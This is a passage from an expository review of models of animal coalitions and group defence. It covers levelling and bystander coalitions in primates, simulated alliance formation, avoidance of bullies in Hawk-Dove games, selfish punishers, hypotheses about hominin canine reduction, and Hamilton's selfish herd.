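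The weaker animals must still gain from each other's help, and they are more likely to if they have almost no hope of winning alone. In *Coalitions in theory and reality*, a review of models and field evidence, Bissonnette, Perry and colleagues (2015) note that the model predicts more two-against-one coalitions when strength reliably predicts the winner. According to Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, primate alliances meet all these conditions: synergy is below 1, strength reliably predicts the winner, and animals vary widely in strength.

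It is less clear how the strongest animal fares against such a coalition. Under Ihara's formula, it would still do better than either attacker because their synergy is below 1. But if strength decides fights more sharply than the formula implies, a pair only slightly stronger than its target will nearly always win, and the strongest animal will do worst.

### Levelling coalitions among male primates

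Primate groups often contain many more than three males, who compete for a limited number of fertilisations. A levelling coalition is a revolutionary coalition that spreads matings or food more evenly without changing ranks. Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, asked when such coalitions should form. They assumed that each male's share of the fertilisations is smaller than that of the male ranked just above him by a fixed fraction b. If the top male's share is x₁, the share of the male at rank i is

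xᵢ = (1 − b)^(i−1) x₁

When b is 1, the top male fathers all the young. When b is close to 0, the males have nearly equal shares. A top male can guard fertile females more easily when there are few of them and they are fertile at different times, so b is higher in those conditions.

Pandit and van Schaik measured a coalition's strength by adding up its members' shares of fertilisations rather than their fighting abilities. They assumed that what a male stands to gain affects how hard he fights, and that this matters more than differences in physical strength. Fighting ability enters the model only by determining rank.

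Take a coalition of m males with neighbouring ranks, the lowest of whom has rank p. It outweighs the top male if its members' shares add up to more than x₁. Summing the shares and dividing by x₁ gives

[(1 − b)^(p−m) − (1 − b)^p] / b > 1

which rearranges to

m > ln(1 + b/(1 − b)^p) / |ln(1 − b)|

In a group of eleven males, a coalition that includes the lowest-ranking one (p = 11) needs three members when b is 0.1, six when it is 0.2, eight when it is 0.3, and ten, which is every male except the top one, when it is 0.4. At 0.5, the combined share of these ten is just below the top male's. Once b reaches one half, the shares of all the males below the top one add up to less than his own, however many males the group has. Coalitions of higher-ranking males can need fewer members. When b is 0.1, the males at ranks 6 and 7 together outweigh the top male.

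This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because every member must also gain from a more equal division. At b = 0.4, the ten males could overpower the top one only with the help of the male at rank 2, who already gets 24 percent of the fertilisations. If the coalition reduced the effective value of b to 0.3, his share would fall to 21 percent, so he should refuse to join. In a group of eleven, the second male loses by levelling at almost any value of b below one half, so the real limit for levelling coalitions is about 0.38.

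Even willing partners may disagree about how much to level the shares. At b = 0.3, the eight males at ranks 4 to 11 can outweigh the top male, and all of them gain if b falls to 0.2. The rank-4 male's share rises from 10.5 to 11.2 percent and the lowest male's from 0.9 to 2.3 percent, while the top male's falls from 31 to 22 percent. If b fell below about 0.2, the rank-4 male's share would shrink again, but the lowest male's would keep growing.

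Pandit and van Schaik assumed that shares continue to decline with rank when coalitions are active, so the top male always does best in this model, though by a smaller margin than without coalitions. They also assumed that high-ranking males never join forces against the attackers, which rules out conservative coalitions. As a side effect, low-ranking males outside the coalition also gain from levelling. When the males at ranks 6 and 7 attack, those at ranks 8 to 11 are free riders who benefit without fighting. Pandit and van Schaik recognised this as unrealistic but accepted it to keep the model simple.

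The model correctly predicted that most male baboons in levelling coalitions would hold middle or low ranks and that partners would tend to have neighbouring ranks. But it predicted that coalitions of about six would be the most common in a group of eleven, while the average in field studies is between two and three. Pandit and van Schaik tried adding a penalty for coordination, subtracting 0.004 of all fertilisations from each member's share for every pair in the coalition. Each male loses 0.012 in a coalition of three, which has three pairs, but 0.112 in a coalition of eight, which has 28. The larger loss is about as much as the highest-ranking of the eight could hope to father. The penalty made the predicted coalitions smaller, but it also pushed membership towards the lowest ranks, which does not match the records. They concluded that coordination is probably not the main limit on coalition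 size. A shortage of suitable partners might be, since most males in these coalitions are past their prime. Another possible limit is that only one partner ends up with the female each time, so males in large coalitions would have to keep track of their average returns.

The prediction about b has better support. In southern Africa, top male baboons tend to monopolise paternity, and levelling coalitions are absent. In East Africa, where rank has less effect on paternity, such coalitions occur in all the baboon populations. This contrast supports the model, though other differences between the populations could also explain it. If the model is right, weaker males combine mainly where the strongest male's share of paternity was already fairly small.

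### Choosing a side in someone else's fight

According to Bissonnette and colleagues, the coalitions that field workers most often report begin when an animal steps into a fight between two others. Ihara built three models of this situation. In each, two of three animals, chosen at random, come into conflict over a prize. The third knows the fighting abilities of all three and can help either side or stay out. If it stays out, it neither gains nor loses anything. If it helps, it wins or loses with its partner, and every animal on the losing side suffers the same penalty. The partner cannot refuse the help.

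The models differ only in how the winners divide the prize. The comparison here uses abilities of 5, 4 and 3, a prize worth 1 and a penalty of 0.2 for losing. Without coalitions, the three animals' average payoffs per conflict are 0.339, 0.273 and 0.188, from strongest to weakest.

In the first model, each partner gets the full value of the prize. This suits contests over rank, where both winners may rise above the loser, or contests over more food than two animals can eat. The bystander then prefers the stronger side, because a stronger ally wins more often and does not reduce the bystander's reward. With synergy at 1, the averages are 0.667, 0.533 and 0.267. The strongest animal always does best when synergy is 1 or more, and revolutionary coalitions never form.

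In the second model, the partners split a fixed prize equally. A strong ally still takes no more than a weak one, so the bystander makes the same choice as before, but the prize must be twice as large to make helping worthwhile. The average payoffs are 0.306, 0.283 and 0.156. Help can harm the animal that receives it. Suppose the weakest animal has an ability of 1 and joins the strongest against the middle one. This raises the strongest animal's chance of winning from 56 to 60 percent, but the helper takes half the prize, so the strongest animal's expected payoff from that fight falls from 0.47 to 0.22. Over all conflicts, the strongest animal averages 0.36, slightly less than the 0.38 of the middle animal, which never has to share with the weakest.

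Revolutionary coalitions appear only in the third model, where partners divide a fixed prize in proportion to their fighting abilities. A stronger ally makes winning more likely but takes more of the prize. If synergy is 1 and losing costs nothing, these effects cancel exactly. Suppose the weakest animal watches the other two fight. If it joins the strongest, it wins two thirds of the time and then gets three eighths of the prize, for an average of one quarter. If it joins the middle animal, it wins seven times in twelve and then gets three sevenths, which also averages one quarter.

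The bystander's choice therefore depends on synergy and the cost of losing. A cost of losing favours the stronger side, which loses less often. Synergy above 1 favours the weaker side, because a good team can win without a strong partner and the bystander can keep more of the prize. Let x, y and z be the abilities from strongest to weakest, s the synergy, and k the cost of losing divided by the value of the prize. The middle animal backs the weakest against the strongest if

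s > 1 + k(x + y + z)/y

and the weakest backs the middle animal against the strongest if

s > 1 + k(x + y + z)/z

If the animals' abilities are 5, 4 and 3 and k is 0.2, these thresholds are 1.6 and 1.8. The strongest animal has a similar threshold, 1.48, above which it backs the weakest against the middle one. So every bystander sides with the stronger of the two opponents when synergy is 1 and with the weaker when it is 2. The average payoffs are as follows.

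| | Strongest (5) | Middle (4) | Weakest (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalitions | 0.339 | 0.273 | 0.188 |
| Synergy 1 | 0.361 | 0.256 | 0.128 |
| Synergy 1.5 | 0.419 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Synergy 1.7 | 0.343 | 0.163 | 0.244 |
| Synergy 2 | 0.231 | 0.259 | 0.262 |

Better teamwork helps the strongest animal at first, because others still join it and make it more likely to win. At a teamwork level of 1.5, it does considerably better than it would without coalitions. Its payoff drops sharply once the other two prefer each other as partners, and at a level of 2 the weakest animal has the highest payoff and the strongest has the lowest.

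The weakest animal's lead at a synergy of 2 is very small, and the preference that produces it is also very small. When the strongest and middle animals fight, the weakest expects 0.263 from joining the middle one and 0.260 from joining the strongest. An animal would need very good judgement, or a lot of experience, to tell the difference.

People sometimes prefer weak partners too. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* describes experiments with a modified board game in which one player moved three spaces for each point on the die and the other two moved two. The strongest player always won if no coalition formed, but any two players could add their multipliers after agreeing how to split a money prize. The coalition included the strongest player in only 28.9 percent of cases. A strong partner was no advantage because any pair could beat the third player. The players could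 also bargain in words before committing, which animals cannot do.

### Whether taking still pays the strongest animal

The strongest animal can do worst of the three and still gain by fighting. At a synergy of 2, it faces the other two together whenever it is in a conflict. It wins only 26 percent of these fights, but its expected payoff after the cost of losing is 0.116, so it should keep fighting if giving way would leave it with nothing. At this cost of losing, giving way would be better only if the pair had more than five times its strength, which would take a synergy of about 3.6.

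The weaker animals also take from each other. When the middle and weakest animals fight at a synergy of 2, the strongest backs the weakest, and the middle animal's expected payoff falls from 0.486 to 0.04. The weakest animal does best overall partly because the strongest helps it at the middle animal's expense.

The bystander's behaviour is stable in these models. Ihara assumed that animals choose the option with the highest payoff and did not derive this from selection, but the result would also hold if they inherited the choice as a rule. Each fight has only one bystander and its partner cannot refuse, so the bystander's best choice does not depend on what other animals would do in its place. A rare mutant that chose differently would get less as a bystander and no more as a fighter, so the rule meets the first condition for an evolutionarily stable strategy. The models do not test whether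 starting conflicts is stable, because chance decides which two animals fight.

### Why the models disagree

Stamatopoulos, Sengupta and colleagues (2009), in *A game-theoretic model of coalition formation among primates*, also considered animals that know each other's strength and compete for food. In their model, one animal proposes a coalition to another, which accepts or rejects it. Proposals continue until a coalition forms or the animals have rejected every possible coalition. Partners divide the food in proportion to their strength, and losing a fight carries no penalty.

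All three types of coalition can occur in this model. According to Bissonnette and colleagues, the two weaker animals unite against the strongest only if it is far enough ahead of them. If the three are close in strength, the two strongest unite against the weakest. In all other cases, the strongest and the weakest unite against the animal in the middle.

| Model | What animals know | Cost of losing | Choice of partner | Division of the prize | Coalitions |
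|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt | Own strength | Yes | None: any two seekers unite | Equal | Revolutionary |
| Pandit and van Schaik | All ranks | Optional | Each member must gain | By rank | Revolutionary |
| Stamatopoulos and colleagues | All strengths | No | Both must agree | By strength | All three |
| Ihara, first two models | All strengths | Yes | Helper decides | Full prize each, or equal | Conservative and bridging |
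| Ihara, third model | All strengths | Yes | Helper decides | By strength | All three |

The models disagree most about the effect of synergy. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt found that two-against-one coalitions are more likely when synergy is below 1, but in the third of Ihara's models, revolutionary coalitions form only when synergy is at least 1 + 2k, or 1.4 when k is 0.2, and for many combinations of strengths the threshold is higher. The results differ partly because Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt allow all three animals to share without fighting, and good teamwork encourages them to do so. In Ihara's models somebody always fights, and good teamwork mainly changes which side the bystander prefers. If primate partners fight less well together than the sum of their strengths, as Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt say, Ihara's conditions for the weakest to do best may be rare outside humans.

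An animal that knows only its own strength cannot pick a partner for being strong or weak. Knowing all the strengths makes conservative and bridging coalitions possible, but does not guarantee them. In Ihara's earlier model (2020), animals had full information and divided the prize by strength, yet only revolutionary coalitions formed. One animal chose which of the others to attack, so it could avoid attacking an animal whose help it wanted. Losing carried no penalty, and a bystander had to fight the winner afterwards.

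Ihara attributes the wider range of coalitions in the newer model to the cost of losing and to the fighters' inability to choose who helps them. The cost makes a strong partner, which loses less often, more attractive. If that cost approaches zero and synergy is above 1, the two weaker animals always support each other against the strongest. The strongest still supports the weakest against the middle animal, even though the weakest would prefer the middle animal as a partner.

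The formula for the chance of winning can also affect who allies with whom. Stamatopoulos and colleagues assumed no synergy and no cost of losing. Under Ihara's formula, a bystander would then gain equally from joining either side. But their model uses a different formula, in which, according to Bissonnette and colleagues, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths. This changes how much an ally adds, so it can give the bystander a preference. To tell which formula fits a species, field workers would have to measure how often animals of known strength beat each other.

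Bissonnette and colleagues object more broadly to models that calculate each animal's best choice, because selection may not have produced such good judgement when there are many possible behaviours and each animal's success depends on what the others do. Ihara doubts whether animals can manage the sequence of proposals and replies that Stamatopoulos and colleagues assume. Choosing sides in an existing fight is simpler, but an animal must still compare two possible partners. Animals might instead learn from the results of past fights or support familiar partners, and these habits could build alliances over time that no model of a single contest can describe.

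### A hypothesis about human canine teeth

Ihara used the payoff reversal to suggest why male canine teeth became smaller early in human evolution. Male primates fight members of their own group with their canines. *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an early member of the human lineage, had reduced upper canines and had lost the arrangement of teeth that keeps the canines sharp in other apes. If weaker males could cooperate so effectively that the strongest males fathered fewer young than their rivals, selection might have favoured smaller canines and less aggression.

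The hypothesis depends on what the males were competing for. In the model where both winners receive the full prize, the strongest animal always does best, so coalitions over rank should not select for weaker males. Matings are a fixed prize that partners must divide, so Ihara attributes the selection to competition for matings. The partners must also have worked together well, perhaps because they could communicate and coordinate an attack better than other apes. Ihara suggests that these abilities could later have helped early humans teach each other to make stone tools.

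The process might have reinforced itself. Smaller canines should make losing less dangerous, which lowers the cost of losing, k, and makes weaker partners more attractive. With abilities of 5, 4 and 3, the weakest animal backs the middle one once synergy reaches 1.8 if k is 0.2, but once it reaches 1.2 if k is 0.05. This is a hypothesis, because the model doesn't include genes for canine size or changes over generations. It shows only that coalitions could have given weaker males an advantage under certain conditions.

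The fossil evidence fits the idea of reduced male aggression but doesn't identify coalitions as the cause. Suwa (2021), in *Canine sexual dimorphism in Ardipithecus ramidus was nearly human-like*, concluded that male canines had shrunk drastically before *Ardipithecus ramidus* and the earliest known members of the human lineage. The difference between the sexes changed little afterwards. Suwa also interpreted this as a sign of weak male aggression. According to Popular Archaeology's *Canine tooth sexual dimorphism in human evolution*, which reproduces a news release about the research, Suwa proposed female choice as the likely cause. If females preferred less aggressive males, smaller canines could have spread without any coalitions.

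Later changes in the teeth suggest still other causes. Püschel, Avaria-Llautureo and Venditti, in *Female driven reduction of sexual dimorphism in hominins*, estimated the average canine widths of males and females in a range of fossil species. Canines became narrower over time, and the trend was about equally strong in both sexes. Competition between males would not by itself explain why female canines shrank. Püschel and colleagues list several explanations that could apply to both sexes, including that canines were used more like incisors, that hand-held tools replaced teeth as weapons, and that the mechanics of the skull changed. This trend may have a different cause from the earlier reduction in male canine size, which Suwa places before the oldest known fossils of the lineage. *Comparative Context of Hard-Tissue Sexual Dimorphism in Early Hominins*, a review of sex differences in early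 human fossils, describes the reasons for the smaller canines as unclear and mentions both weaker sexual selection for large canines and changes in chewing.

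## Simulated groups: alliances, bystanders and avoidance of the strong

The coalition models describe one contest at a time, usually among three animals, and most can be solved with algebra. But a group of 20 contains 190 pairs, and if the animals' memories of past fights affect whom they help next, researchers can rarely calculate the outcome directly. Instead, they usually write rules of behaviour, have a computer apply them over thousands of contests and see what the group settles into. These simulations let them study how alliances form, how long they last and whether power changes hands.

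A simulation shows the consequences of its rules, which real animals may or may not follow. In some simulations, the animals learn but never reproduce. Any habit they settle into may be stable, but this is a weaker result than an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) because the habit hasn't competed with inherited alternatives.

### Alliances that grow out of shared fights

Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, simulated groups of animals whose fighting abilities varied widely. Any two animals could come into conflict. In the standard runs, every other animal in the group had a one in two chance of noticing the fight, and those that noticed could join either side or stay out. Their choice depended only on affinity, a number that sums up how past fights have disposed one animal towards another, and not on who was likely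 to win.

If an animal's affinity for one of the fighters is x, the chance that it helps is

1 / (1 + ((1 − β)/β) e^(−ηx))

where β is the chance of helping a stranger and η sets how quickly help increases with affinity. Gavrilets and colleagues normally set β at 0.05 and η at 0.5. The chance of helping was therefore 5 percent for a stranger, 39 percent at an affinity of 5 and 89 percent at an affinity of 10.

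A coalition's strength was the sum of its members' abilities multiplied by their number, so synergy was 2 for a pair, 3 for a trio and so on. Two animals, each with an ability of 2, would beat one with an ability of 3 in eight fights out of eleven.

After each fight, affinity rose by 1 between animals that had won together and by 0.5 between those that had lost together, and fell by 0.5 between opponents. All affinities also faded towards zero by about 5 percent per unit of time, during which each animal started one fight on average.

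Depending on the conditions, either no alliances formed or at least one very strong alliance appeared, whose members always supported each other. Alliances were more likely in larger groups, and when animals were more likely to notice fights, readier to help and slower to forget. A small change in any of these factors could move the group from no alliances to a strong one.

The change is abrupt because affinity reinforces itself. At the standard settings, two strangers in a group of 20 fight on the same side roughly once every nine units of time. They oppose each other about twice as often, but an opposed fight lowers affinity by only half a point, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Some pairs, however, happen to win together several times within a short period. If their affinity for each other reaches 5, each helps the other nearly eight times as often, so they win together more often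 and their affinity keeps rising. If animals notice fewer fights or forget faster, affinity fades before the next joint fight and this process never starts.

Once alliances formed, an animal's success depended mainly on the size and strength of its alliance. Members of the same alliance had similar success whatever their individual strength, but success could differ enormously between alliances. Weak animals in a strong alliance could take from stronger animals outside it.

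Gavrilets and colleagues then added births and deaths. Each new animal copied some of the affinities of a parent or another role model. When new animals copied weakly, the group kept a few alliances, which lost members to death and recruited newcomers with no ties. They compared this pattern to the one seen in male chimpanzees in Uganda and in bottlenose dolphins off Western Australia and eastern Scotland. When new animals copied faithfully, large alliances won more fights, their members left more successors, and the successors joined the same alliance. Within several generations, a single alliance could include the whole group.

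Taking continues at that point because the model fixes how often conflicts begin. Stronger animals still do slightly better, but no animal falls far behind.

The whole-group alliance did not always last. From an approximation, Gavrilets and colleagues conjectured that it is stable if

2αNω²/μ > 10(V/m² + 1 − ω²)

where α is the rate at which each animal starts conflicts, N is the size of the group, ω is the chance of noticing a fight and μ is the rate of forgetting. The mean and variance of the four possible changes in affinity are m and V. With the standard values the right-hand side comes to 277.5. For a group of 20, the left-hand side is 200 if μ is 0.05 and 400 if μ is 0.025. The alliance should therefore break up at the normal rate of forgetting and survive if animals forget half as fast. The published runs agree with this: at the normal rate, one alliance gradually absorbed the group,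 fell apart through internal conflicts and began to form again.

In the run that cycled, the dominant alliance stayed fairly stable as long as at least one animal remained outside it. Joint victories over the outsider maintained the members' affinity for each other. Once no outsiders were left, the members fought only among themselves. Weak animals may therefore cooperate best when they have an outsider to defeat together.

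Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, also found a sudden change when they simulated individuals who wanted to dominate and resented being dominated. As the individuals' capacity for language grew, gossip turned private resentment into coalitions against the top individual, until a coalition of the whole population abruptly became dominant. This model requires language, so it applies only to humans.

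### Why a bystander gains by helping the victim

Both models of whole-group alliances address a pattern in human societies. Most known hunter-gatherers live without strong leaders. Drawing on observations of living foragers, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that they stay that way because ordinary members act together against anyone who tries to dominate. He thought the habit might have begun with an African ape that lived 5 to 7 million years ago, and inferred that its lower-ranking members probably formed coalitions to limit the power of those at the top.

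It isn't obvious why an animal would take the first step and defend a victim to which it owes nothing. Gavrilets offered an answer four years after the alliance model, in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012). The bystander benefits because the robber is also its rival. If a group can raise only so many young, each animal's success depends on how its food compares with everyone else's. Let R be the food an animal has collected. Its share of the group's young is

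Rᵃ / (sum of Rᵃ over the whole group)

where a measures how strongly reproduction favours the best-fed. If a is above 1, an animal with twice the food has more than twice the young.

Suppose a is 2, and a robber, a bystander and a victim have 5, 4 and 3 units of food. The bystander's share of the young is 16/50, or 32 percent. If the robber takes one unit from the victim, the amounts become 6, 4 and 2, and the bystander's share falls to 16/56, or 29 percent. The bystander's share falls even though it has lost no food, because the robber gains more in reproduction than the victim loses. The bystander could give up as much as 0.31 of a unit to prevent the theft and still have at least as large a share as if the theft had happened.

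The argument depends on the value of *a*. If *a* is 1, the theft makes no difference to the bystander, and if *a* is below 1, the bystander gains from it. Field workers would therefore need to know how reproduction changes with food or rank before applying the argument to a species.

Group size also matters, because an animal with many rivals gains less from holding back one of them. If seven more animals with 4 units each join the group of three, the same theft reduces the bystander's share of the young only from 9.9 to 9.5 percent. Preventing it is then worth 0.08 of a unit, about a quarter as much as in the group of three.

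Gavrilets tested whether this benefit was large enough for helping to evolve. According to Gavrilets's slides on the model, every animal that found food was challenged by another, and either could fight or give way. Animals inherited one threshold for fighting as an owner and another for fighting as a challenger, each setting how strong they had to be relative to their opponent. Without bystanders, and if fights were damaging, the animals evolved much the same rule as in the two-animal models. Weaker owners gave up their food without a fight, animals showed little respect for ownership, and reproduction remained very unequal.

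Gavrilets then let one other animal witness each conflict, and gave every animal a third inherited threshold, which determined whether it helped the owner. The helper never received food and could lose fitness in the fight, so its direct payoff was always zero or negative. Gavrilets simulated 200 groups of ten under every combination of three values for each of six factors, including the losses from fighting, how accurately animals judged strength, and the synergy between partners.

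Helping evolved under some of these conditions, and robbery became much rarer, although it persisted and the groups never became completely equal. The animals did not need to be related, repay favours or have reputations for helping to evolve. They evolved to help when they and the owner were together strong enough to make it feasible. Where helping was common, owners also became readier to defend their food.

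The conditions were demanding. A coalition's strength was the partners' average ability multiplied by 2 to some power, and Gavrilets reported that this power had to be at least 3. That is a synergy of at least 4, meaning that two partners would have to fight with at least four times the sum of their separate strengths. By contrast, revolutionary coalitions in the three-animal models could form at a synergy of less than 2, and Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt thought that primate partners fall below 1. If they are right, the bystander's benefit is real but usually too small to make primates intervene. Early humans might have reached the required level with weapons or planned attacks, though that would need separate evidence.

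Like a joint attack, this help is mutually beneficial towards the partner and selfish towards the target. The bystander gains offspring by helping, not just a better relative position, because the model gives each group a fixed number of young to divide. If a robber's extra young did not reduce anyone else's, the bystander would have no reason to help.

Group size has opposite effects in the two models. In the 2008 model, large groups favour alliances because they contain more fights to join, which builds affinity faster. In the 2012 model, they discourage helping because the benefit of stopping one theft is spread among more rivals. So whether a large group protects its weaker members better than a small one may depend on whether animals help out of familiarity or because of the effect on their rivals.

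### Keeping away from the strong

A weaker animal may not need allies if it can avoid the strongest. In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated groups, usually of 20 ranked animals, whose members visited each other and played a version of the Hawk-Dove game. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk got 1 and the Dove got 0.4. Two Doves got 0.6 each. When both animals played Hawk, the higher-ranked one got f, which varied from 0 to 1, and the other got nothing.

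The animals learned over a million rounds by repeating whatever had brought them high payoffs, and they could behave differently as hosts and as visitors. When rank made no difference, they settled on a peaceful convention in which either visitors acted as Hawks and hosts as Doves, or the reverse. Each meeting then gave one animal a payoff of 1 and the other 0.4, an average of 0.7, which is higher than the average for two Doves.

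The strongest animal abandons the convention once f exceeds 0.4, because it always wins its fights and so gets f by fighting a Hawk, compared with 0.4 by giving way. Lower-ranked animals lose some of their fights, so they need a larger reward. An animal that outranks a fraction R of the others does better by fighting a Hawk whenever R × f is above 0.4. In a group of 20, that holds for the top four animals when f is 0.5 and for the top nine when f is 0.7.

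Foley and colleagues call animals that always act as Hawks bullies. When animals met at random, most of the group could keep to the convention as long as there were only a few bullies. The lowest-ranked animal loses every fight, but it can gain by acting as a Hawk when it visits if fewer than half of its hosts fight back. With nine bullies among its 19 possible hosts, just under half would fight back. In the simulations, the convention collapsed when f was near 0.7. The top half of the group then always acted as Hawks and the bottom half always acted as Doves. This is again the "fight if stronger, retreat if weaker" rule, which the animals reached by learning.

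Foley and colleagues then let the animals choose whom to visit. Visiting a bully brought poor returns, so the others stopped doing so and visited animals they outranked. The peaceful convention survived at every value of f. Bullies peaked at about 20 percent of the group when f was 0.7 and made up about 15 percent at 0.9. When winning a fight yields almost as much as meeting no resistance, the top animal no longer prefers peaceful hosts. It also visits other high-ranking animals, which do better by giving way to it.

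This protection needs no joint attack, so no animal is tempted to let others take the risk. But it is incomplete, because an animal can avoid visiting a bully but can't refuse a visit from one. The top animal still visits a host in every round and acts as a Hawk there. It loses only the payoffs that visitors would have brought.

Those lost payoffs matter because even a host that gives way gets 0.4. The lowest-ranked animal receives the most visitors, so it does better overall than the bullies. In the usual Hawk-Dove game, a Dove gets nothing from a Hawk, so an animal that everyone visited would be robbed more often. The lowest-ranked animal's advantage therefore applies more to meetings that benefit both sides, such as shared foraging, than to outright theft of food.

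The surviving convention is also odd, because hosts give way to visitors. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that respect for owners seems more common in nature, and owners usually won in the field studies of butterflies.

In the third version, rank depended on an animal's accumulated payoffs, and cycles appeared once f reached 0.4. A high-ranking animal learned to act as a Hawk at home. The others learned to avoid it, so it received fewer payoffs and its rank fell. It then became more peaceful, attracted visitors, accumulated payoffs and rose again. The cycles were shorter when f was larger, because top animals became aggressive sooner. Every animal spent similar amounts of time at each rank, so inequality disappeared in the long run even though the group usually had a bully.

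| | Random meetings, fixed ranks | Chosen partners, fixed ranks | Chosen partners, changing ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies | Up to half the group | About 20 percent at most | Each animal for a time |
| Meetings that end in a fight | 31 percent | Very few | About 11 percent |
| Who does best | High-ranking animals | Low-ranking animals | All equal over time |

The cycles require both partner choice and changeable power, because animals must be able to isolate a bully and isolation must then weaken it. When simulated animals changed partners very slowly, the cycles became so long that the same individuals effectively stayed dominant. Power that comes from food reserves or body condition might fall quickly enough for a cycle, but power that comes from adult body size probably would not.

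### Selfish animals that punish selfishness

A bully in Foley's model suffers because others avoid it. Selfish animals may also limit each other directly, since each does best as the only selfish animal in its group. In *Selfishness as second-order altruism*, Eldakar and Wilson (2008) modelled a "selfish punisher" strategy, which exploits altruists and punishes other selfish animals, including other selfish punishers. Altruists and selfish punishers could coexist in a stable equilibrium.

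Binghamton University's news release about the work, *Researchers explore altruism's unexpected ally*, explains that selfish punishers can invade when rare but then limit each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a selfish punisher gains 1 unit by exploiting others instead of helping them. If the whole group were selfish punishers, it would lose 4 units through punishment, 3 from being punished and 1 from the effort of punishing. With fewer selfish punishers, it would lose proportionally less. A rare selfish punisher therefore does almost a full unit better than the altruists. Once a quarter of the group are selfish punishers, each loses as much through punishment as it gains by exploitation, so they stop spreading and selfishness persists at a limited frequency, as in the Hawk-Dove game.

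With the same numbers, however, a selfish animal that never punished would save the effort of punishing. When a quarter of the group were selfish punishers, it would lose only 0.75 to punishment and so would be 0.25 better off than they were. Eldakar and Wilson describe the arrangement as a division of labour, in which the gains from selfishness help to offset the losses from punishing. But punishing must still bring the punisher more than it loses by doing it, for instance by leaving it more altruists to exploit. This is most likely in a small group, for the same reason that Gavrilets's bystanders gain most in small groups.

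Eldakar and Wilson's idea that selfish animals punish emerged from an earlier simulation. *Selfish Punishment* (Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson, 2007) found that altruism and punishment became negatively correlated, so the animals that punished tended to be the selfish ones. The result depended on punishment being a heavy burden on the punisher. Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters* reports that selfish punishers became rarer as that burden fell. Wilson's explanation was that many others then punish too.

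Scientific American gives the example of tree wasps, among which some workers lay eggs but sting others that try to. The case is suggestive, but wasps in a colony are usually related, so kinship could also favour such policing. Wilson accepted that the model's mixture of altruists and selfish animals need not be the best one for the group, and relied on competition between groups to limit exploitation. This is open to the older objection that selection between groups is slow. Without competition between groups, the model explains why selfish animals don't take over, but not why they should be few.

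### What the animals must know and whether they can leave

None of these models requires an animal to work out the best coalition in advance. Gavrilets and colleagues considered this an advantage, because apes could hardly solve the equations in many earlier models. But in their own model, each animal in a group of 20 must still recognise 19 others and keep a separate affinity for each. The whole-group alliance forms only if young animals also take on the friendships and enmities of their elders. Otherwise a few competing alliances form, so the more egalitarian outcome depends on a stronger assumption about social learning.

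Because alliances appear abruptly, a modest difference in memory or attention between two species could produce very different societies. Gavrilets and colleagues suggested that humans crossed such a threshold and other apes did not, but said this remains to be tested. Their result depends on numbers mattering more than individual strength. They speculated that hierarchy returned with the first civilisations because control of weapons, food and information came to matter more than the number of supporters.

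The 2008 model is also a weak test of free riding. Its rules for helping are fixed, so no mutant can appear that accepts help but never gives it. Such an animal would still gain some affinity, because a helper that wins alongside it comes to like it more. It would do badly mainly because joining a fight in this model carries no risk of injury, so staying out would lose it a chance at the prize without making it any safer. If fights were dangerous, staying out might benefit the animal.

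The animals in the 2012 model need no memory, but they must judge whether two animals together can beat a third. Helping evolved more readily when they judged strength accurately. Each conflict has only one witness, so that witness can't leave the helping to another. Gavrilets expected the effect to be stronger if several animals could help. A larger coalition would be more likely to win, but each witness would gain from the robber's defeat whether or not it helped, so some might hold back.

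Foley's animals need less insight. They don't know anyone's rank and only remember how well each visit turned out. The convention persisted even when they learned about partners very slowly. But they must be free to go elsewhere. If they have to meet at random, a large enough reward for winning fights produces the hierarchy of Hawks and Doves. They also lose nothing by avoiding a host, since another is always available.

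Real animals often lose something by leaving. *Despotic aggression in pre-moulting painted buntings* applied Eldakar and Wilson's model to small songbirds that compete for patches rich in food, and predicted that the dominant older males would be the most common selfish punishers. The subordinate green birds seem to leave a patch when the harassment harms them more than the food benefits them, which limits how much a dominant bird can take from them without driving them away. An animal that depends on its group for protection from predators has more to lose by leaving, so a strong neighbour could take more from it.

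## Models of herds and shared defence

Animals that protect each other from predators by living in a group may lose nothing by doing so. If a predator picks one victim at random from a group of N animals, each animal's chance of being picked is 1/N, or 10 percent in a group of ten and 2 percent in a group of fifty. Foster and Treherne (1981) call this the dilution effect in *Evidence for the dilution effect in the selfish herd from fish predation*.

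Dilution protects an animal only if predators don't find larger groups proportionally more often. If predators attack a group of ten three times as often as a lone animal and kill one member each time, each member has three tenths of the lone animal's risk. The advantage disappears if they attack the group ten times as often, or if they find it no more often than a lone animal but eat all ten. Inman and Krebs, in *Predation and group living*, discuss whether grouping therefore benefits animals only when attacks increase more slowly than group size and each attack spares most of the group.

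An animal that joins a group of nine lowers each member's risk per attack from 11 to 10 percent. It joins to lower its own risk, so the benefit to the others is a by-product.

### Frogs around a pond

An animal's risk of being eaten also depends on its position in the group. Hamilton explained why in *Geometry for the Selfish Herd* (1971), which the blog post *This Week's Citation Classic* (2007) quotes and summarises. In his model, a colony of frogs shares a circular pond with a water snake that hunts at a certain time of day. Shortly before then, the frogs climb onto the rim, but they go no further because they fear predators on land. The snake puts its head out of the water and takes the nearest frog.

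If the snake may appear anywhere, a frog's risk depends on how much of the rim is closer to it than to any other frog. This stretch, called its domain of danger, covers half the gap on each side. Suppose ten frogs sit 1 metre apart around a 10-metre rim. Each has a domain of 1 metre and a 10 percent risk. One frog then jumps into the middle of a gap elsewhere on the rim. Its domain shrinks to half a metre and its risk to 5 percent. The risk to its two new neighbours also falls, to 7.5 percent each. But the two frogs it left behind now have a 2-metre gap between them, and their risk rises to 15 percent each.

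The jump is selfish because the snake still eats one frog, so the danger shifts to the two frogs left behind. Those two now have even more reason to move, and narrower gaps offer better protection, so the frogs soon collect in heaps. The outermost frogs then struggle to get into the middle.

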